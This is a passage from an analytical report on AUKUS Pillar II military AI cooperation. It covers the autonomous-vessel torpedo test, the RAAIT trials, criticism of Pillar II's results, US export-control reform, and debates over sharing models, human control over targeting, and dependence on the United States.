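On 13 September 2026 Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Officials said neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The torpedo was inert, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). The two navies wanted to prove that the weapon and the vessel worked together mechanically, electrically and in software. They were not testing whether the vessel could find a target or decide to attack it, so the launch is weak evidence of progress in military AI.

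Rafidiarimanda also notes that governments presented the launch as a milestone for the signature project. The US Navy had approved the work as Project Broadsword in February 2026, three months before the Singapore meeting. In the next phase, Project Cutlass, the navies will use another vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and work on tactics and command and control.

### Promises and results

| Promise of December 2023 | Deadline | What is publicly known by December 2026 |
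| --- | --- | --- |
| RAAIT in national programmes | 2024 | Project Arrangement signed in 2024; trials in 2024, 2025 and 2026; early AI Toolbox tested; no reported use in service |
| Common sonobuoy algorithms on the P-8A | None | First use on an Australian aircraft in July 2025, in an exercise; no reported routine use |
| Maritime autonomy series | None in the joint statement; Austin said it would begin in 2024 | Began in 2024 and still running; remote control between continents shown; common control software unfinished |
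| Undersea vehicles through torpedo tubes | None | Launch and recovery by one British and one American submarine; AUKUS contribution unclear |

### The criticism that Pillar II produces demonstrations

By mid-2025 several analysts had concluded that Pillar II was producing too little. In the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, Dean and Nason called it "a solution in search of a problem". They argued that the partners should have started with military needs rather than a list of technologies. Denmark and Edel, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found the priority areas "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused*. They wanted the partners to concentrate on three capabilities, including autonomy. The AI projects would therefore probably survive the cuts these critics had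 in mind.

British MPs reached a similar view about a month before the Singapore meeting, when the House of Commons Defence Committee warned that Pillar II had yet to deliver on its promise and was running out of time to keep its "credibility", as Paul reported in *UK to develop cutting-edge underwater drone tech with US and Australia*. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, who had reviewed AUKUS for the British government, had told the committee in oral evidence published by UK Parliament that a project of this size depends on public and political support. Edel (2026) wrote in *AUKUS Turns Five* in September that the partnership as a whole had built a framework for deterrence and now had to prove that the framework could hold up.

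The governments have replied mainly by pointing to the signature project. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), Marles described it as the three countries "putting real money" into Pillar II. After the San Diego exercise, Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said that Britain was "all in on AUKUS" and pointed to skilled jobs in Frome, Basingstoke and Dorchester. Lovegrove, now the Prime Minister's special representative on AUKUS, ranked the three British-led payloads among the most advanced that any of the partners had fielded, but the partners do not plan to field them until 2027. The jobs are welcome in those towns but do not answer a complaint about what sailors and soldiers have received.

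Australia's purchases are better evidence for the governments' case. Australia decided to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, a decision that Rafidiarimanda attributes partly to AUKUS trials. It also announced A$176 million for 40 more Bluebottles, which will bring its navy's fleet to 55 (McHerron 2026, *AUKUS Pillar II developments*). Both vehicles had taken part at Jervis Bay. But both were developed in Australia, which might have ordered them without its partners' help.

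The most practical version of the criticism came on 3 December 2026 from Bryce Barros, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Barros accepts that the partners have built a useful system for running experiments but argues that a successful experiment does not by itself deliver equipment to users. He wants the partners to start from a military problem that all three share, check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. He would judge Pillar II by how well equipment meets agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

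RAAIT does badly on the second measure. More than three and a half years after Upavon, the partners have not reported fielding any of the technology, and they have never published the requirement it is supposed to meet. The signature project could do much better. If its first payloads arrive in 2027, they will have taken between seven and 19 months from announcement to delivery. Barros's measures may be unfair to software, which a force can adopt gradually and without announcing it, and some of the AI may already be in classified use. The governments could settle much of the argument by saying which units use the AI, without revealing how well it works.

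## How far can and should the three allies share military AI?

The official case for sharing military AI is mainly practical, and starts with reducing duplicated work. Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* that each country used to train its own models on its own data for its own vehicles, but that RAAIT allows "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms". The best official argument is probably that sharing provides more varied training data. A model trained only on American images is trained mostly on the terrain, weather and equipment that American forces film, and British and Australian images can fill some of the gaps.

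Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led Britain's work on AI and autonomy in AUKUS, stressed a different benefit when the UK government reported on RAAIT in August 2024. Singleton said personnel from one country would have the support of systems developed across all three. A British unit could then call on an Australian drone without first checking whether its software could read British data.

There is also a strategic argument for sharing. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* urges the partners to work on three problems in the Indo-Pacific: China's greater numbers, command networks that have to survive attack, and supplying forces under threat. Autonomous vehicles could help offset China's numbers if they are cheap enough to buy in bulk, but the three countries' fleets would have to exchange data to operate as one larger force.

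### Why AI is harder to share than a weapon

An AI model changes whenever engineers retrain it, whereas a missile stays much the same for years after an ally buys it. The model's performance also depends on data that its owner may want to keep secret.

The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* illustrates the difficulty with files marked AUSTEO, or Australian Eyes Only. If engineers train a defence model on years of such files, the files remain restricted to Australians. But the model may now be better at identifying an adversary's submarine, and the marking does not settle who controls that improvement.

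Australia could keep the model as secret as the files, but then it could not share its best models. If it shared the model freely, a recipient could play it thousands of sounds, see which it recognised, and might then work out which submarines Australia had recorded. The partners could also train a shared model only on data that all three are willing to release, and each keep a better one for itself. That is probably the easiest compromise to agree on, but it gives up part of the benefit of pooling data.

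An ally that uses a partner's military AI continues to depend on that partner for updates. The Lowy Institute article compares AI with the F-35 fighter, for which Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to keep producing the data files the aircraft needs. Commercial AI models change even faster, and a supplier may retire one within months. The comparison fits large commercial models better than the recognition models in RAAIT, because a country that holds the weights of a recognition model can go on using it after a partner stops cooperating, although the model will get worse as opponents change their equipment.

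Each country must also test what it uses. If each partner contributes one dataset, one model design and one type of drone, there are three combinations to test when each country uses only its own, and 27 when all the parts are interchangeable. Retraining can change the results for any of them. A treaty also requires Britain and Australia to review whether new weapons comply with international law. The United States has not ratified it, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews under their own policy. The partners have not said publicly how much a model may change before a country has to review it again, or whether one country can rely on another's tests.

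### What US export law allows

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US rules on exporting military equipment and know-how. An American company generally needs State Department approval before it sends a military item abroad, even to a close ally. The rules cover hardware, technical data and "defense services", meaning expert help. An American engineer may therefore need approval to advise a foreign team, even without handing over any files. A foreign recipient also needs American approval before passing a military item to another country.

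Congress changed this for Britain and Australia in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024, which President Joe Biden signed three weeks after the California meeting. Congress told the State Department to exempt the two countries from licensing once the department judged their export controls comparable to American ones. It also set time limits of 30 or 45 days for most of the licence applications companies would still have to make. In the UK government's *Update on AUKUS export reform progress*, published in April 2024 while Shapps was Defence Secretary, ministers predicted that the changes would allow "the closest possible collaboration" between scientists, engineers and defence companies.

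The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, under an interim rule in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). Every party to a transfer must be a government body, a registered American company or a vetted "authorized user" in Britain or Australia. The transfer must take place within the three countries, stay below certain values and involve nothing on the Excluded Technology List.

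That list has no entry for AI or autonomy as such, so whether a company needs a licence to share a model depends mostly on what the model is for.

| Technology | Position under the exemption |
| --- | --- |
| AI and autonomy in general | No entry on the excluded list |
| Source code | The department proposed a specific exclusion in May 2024 and dropped it in August |
| Long-range drones and missiles under an international control regime | Licence still needed, though not for certain drone flight-control systems |
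| Certain underwater acoustic systems for detecting and classifying vessels | Licence still needed, even for unclassified items |
| Uncrewed undersea vehicles | Licence still needed for know-how about classified payloads and classified ways of making vehicles harder to detect |
| Classified jamming and electronic intelligence equipment | Licence still needed |
| New items that fit no other category | Licence needed unless the department decides otherwise |

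The department came closest to a decision on autonomy with the flight-control exception, which favoured sharing. The exception concerns systems that let drones swarm, either by keeping formation without colliding or by coordinating their targeting. The National Law Review had listed uncrewed aircraft among the main exclusions in the draft rule.

The acoustic exclusion is less helpful to AUKUS. It also covers directly related technical data, which under ITAR includes software, so it may well apply to algorithms like those the partners run on sonobuoy data. The entry on undersea payloads could also affect the signature project announced in 2026. One commenter on the rule objected that this entry would disrupt work under both pillars of AUKUS. The department refused to change it, saying it still needed to review such exports to protect critical technologies.

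None of this prevented the early trials. The partners ran Upavon and TORVICE before the exemption existed, and governments have other legal ways to exchange equipment. The exemption matters more to companies, which have to turn a successful trial into a product and maintain it.

Companies can also buy and sell many components that have both civilian and military uses under separate US Commerce Department rules. The department widened licence-free trade with Britain and Australia in April 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that dropping a licence requirement saves an average of about three weeks of processing.

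The US State Department completed its own reform on 30 December 2025 with a final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). By then more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. In three months of licence requests for the two countries, the department found that about 18% concerned excluded technology, and it had processed those in 16.6 days on average. These figures suggest that the remaining barrier is modest for most trade, but the department gave no separate figures for AI, and a count of requests does not measure how important those 18% were.

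The final rule also lets contractors move equipment abroad without a new licence to support the three countries' forces on site, provided that the equipment originally left the United States with approval. This should help a contractor who repairs a drone on an exercise in Japan, but it is less clear that it would cover a recently trained AI model.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the final rule did not shorten the excluded list. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, the three defence ministers promised to widen licence-free trade. That promise may have been the meeting's most consequential result for industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*.

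### Limits on secret information

Permission to export an item does not give a foreign officer the right to see secret information about it. The exemption allows classified transfers, but the companies involved must still follow their own countries' security rules. Officials decide separately how secret a document or dataset is and which nationalities may see it.

One commenter on the 2024 draft rule wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their whole classification policy, so that officials would stop routinely applying markings that keep material from Britain and Australia. The State Department replied that this was outside the scope of its rule, and gave the same answer to a request for common cyber security standards. Both answers were correct, because the department does not control those policies, but they left the complaint unresolved. The problem is worse for AI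 than for most equipment, because one wrongly marked batch of images can keep a model from an ally.

In 2025 the UK government announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud that will strengthen secure links with the United States for defence intelligence and national security staff. Better links will help with material that both countries have already agreed to share, but they won't change the security markings that restrict sharing of other material.

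### Human control over targeting

Britain does not rule out AI in weapons, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks targets. In 2024 the UK government used stronger words for AUKUS, promising "context-appropriate meaningful human control". It also pointed to the 2022 policy in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, a reply to the committee's December 2023 report. British forces would presumably have to follow that policy when they use an ally's model.

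The term "context-appropriate" is hard to interpret. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person chooses an area, a time limit and a type of target in advance and the machine does the rest. Most people would see a large moral difference between these, but the partners have not said publicly which situations call for each.

The one good public example of the stricter version is a RAAIT trial described by Inside Unmanned Systems. Software sent information about a target to an operations centre, and a uniformed "AI officer" checked it before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike. An officer with only a few seconds and a label on a screen can approve a strike without being able to judge it, so the officer's control depended on details such as how long the check took and whether the officer saw the original image or only the software's conclusion. The partners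 have not published those details.

Sharing makes it harder to say who is responsible for an attack. An American team might train a model partly on British images, and an Australian officer might use its output to order a strike. Under international law, the country that carries out the strike remains responsible for it, whoever trained the model. That country therefore needs to know how the model performs and where it fails, which is a strong argument for sharing test results along with the model's weights.

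The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes an explicit Australian doctrine on meaningful human control. The doctrine would define when a person must intervene, and an independent body within the armed forces would check high-risk systems before they entered service. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, an Australian parliamentary subcommittee has also examined the legal and ethical rules that the country needs for autonomous weapons.

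A written doctrine would be especially useful for undersea vehicles. An operator can usually approve an aerial drone's actions during its mission, but a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for hours, so its commander would have to control it mainly before launch, by limiting where it may go and what it may do. The partners plan to deliver the first undersea payloads in 2027, so they have little time to agree on those limits if the payloads include weapons.

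### Dependence on the United States

As Britain and Australia rely more on shared technology, they also depend more on American decisions. Under the 2025 rule, if a British company uses American technical data obtained through the exemption to make a military product, the product remains subject to American re-export controls. Britain would therefore need American permission to transfer it to Japan, even though all three partners want to bring Japan into Pillar II. The State Department also rejected a proposal to let allies approve such transfers themselves.

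The Lowy Institute article describes a more complicated case, in which an Australian defence application runs on servers in Australia and uses Australian secret data but depends on an American company's model and updates. The model would be subject primarily to US law. Australia could lose the use of the application even if it owned most of the parts.

According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, Britain has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies, partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers for AI that is critical to security. In March 2026 the government told its departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI. These policies are compatible with AUKUS, since a country with its own models has more to offer its partners. But money and specialists are limited, and a system designed to be independent may be harder to connect to an ally's.

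Some Australian critics object to the alliance itself rather than to the terms of sharing. William Briggs argues in *Marles puts Australia on frontline of U.S. AI development for China war*, a September 2026 opinion article in Independent Australia, that closer AI ties with the United States would put Australia on the front line of a war with China. He writes mainly about data centres and Marles's trip to the United States, not about RAAIT, but his concern also applies to shared targeting systems, because a country whose forces depend on a common network may find it harder to stay out of a partner's war.

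### China's objection

China has opposed AUKUS from the start. On 16 September 2021, the day after the leaders' announcement, its foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the partnership undermined regional peace and stability and intensified the arms race. Zhao was responding mainly to the submarines, and the partners had not yet held any joint AI trials.

The partners reply that AUKUS makes the region more stable by deterring aggression. China is also developing military AI, so the competition would continue even if the partners cancelled RAAIT. This weakens China's complaint but doesn't disprove it, because each side in an arms race can honestly say that it is responding to the other. The partners' own language has also become more warlike. The UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025) says that ministers discussed ways to speed up Pillar II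 projects, with a focus on "near-term warfighting objectives".

For AI, the more specific danger is an accident. If a Chinese crew finds an unknown underwater vehicle near its submarine, it may be unable to tell whether the vehicle is listening, carrying a weapon or malfunctioning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article recommends channels of communication for such incidents, and including such safeguards in the undersea payload project from the beginning. This seems sensible whether or not China is right about AUKUS, since both sides would benefit from being able to explain a mistake quickly.

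### The UK–US partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain was developing an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States alone. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the partnership is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", by detecting threats and deterring attackers.

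The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the UK government announced in June 2026, is responsible for the British side of the work. It has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, according to the government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The money covers all its work and is not set aside for the partnership. The taskforce's job is to get AI into operational use, the area where RAAIT has made the least visible progress.

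The British government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Burnham gave no further detail in a speech to the United Nations that evening, Stan (2026) reported in *Rise to this moment*. Burnham also promised to seek global AI standards through the G20, hours after President Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. The two governments may therefore find it easier to agree on equipment than on rules for using it.

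Officials say the partnership will build on AUKUS technology, which is plausible. British–American cooperation on military AI is not new. According to ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*, the two countries' defence laboratories had earlier signed a four-year agreement and demonstrated a common platform for sharing data and algorithms. Scher (2026) reported in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* that the two governments also agreed in March 2026 to set common data standards for defences against drones. Two countries can usually agree on a standard faster than three, and Australia could adopt it later.

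But Australia would then be adopting a standard it had not helped write. The likely reason for its absence is that the partnership is partly about protecting British infrastructure and the seas around Europe, where Australia has less at stake. US export law does not explain the absence, because the ITAR exemption treats Britain and Australia alike. Based on public information, the partnership looks more like an addition to AUKUS than a way around it. That would change if the taskforce and the Pentagon began fielding models that Australian forces could not run.
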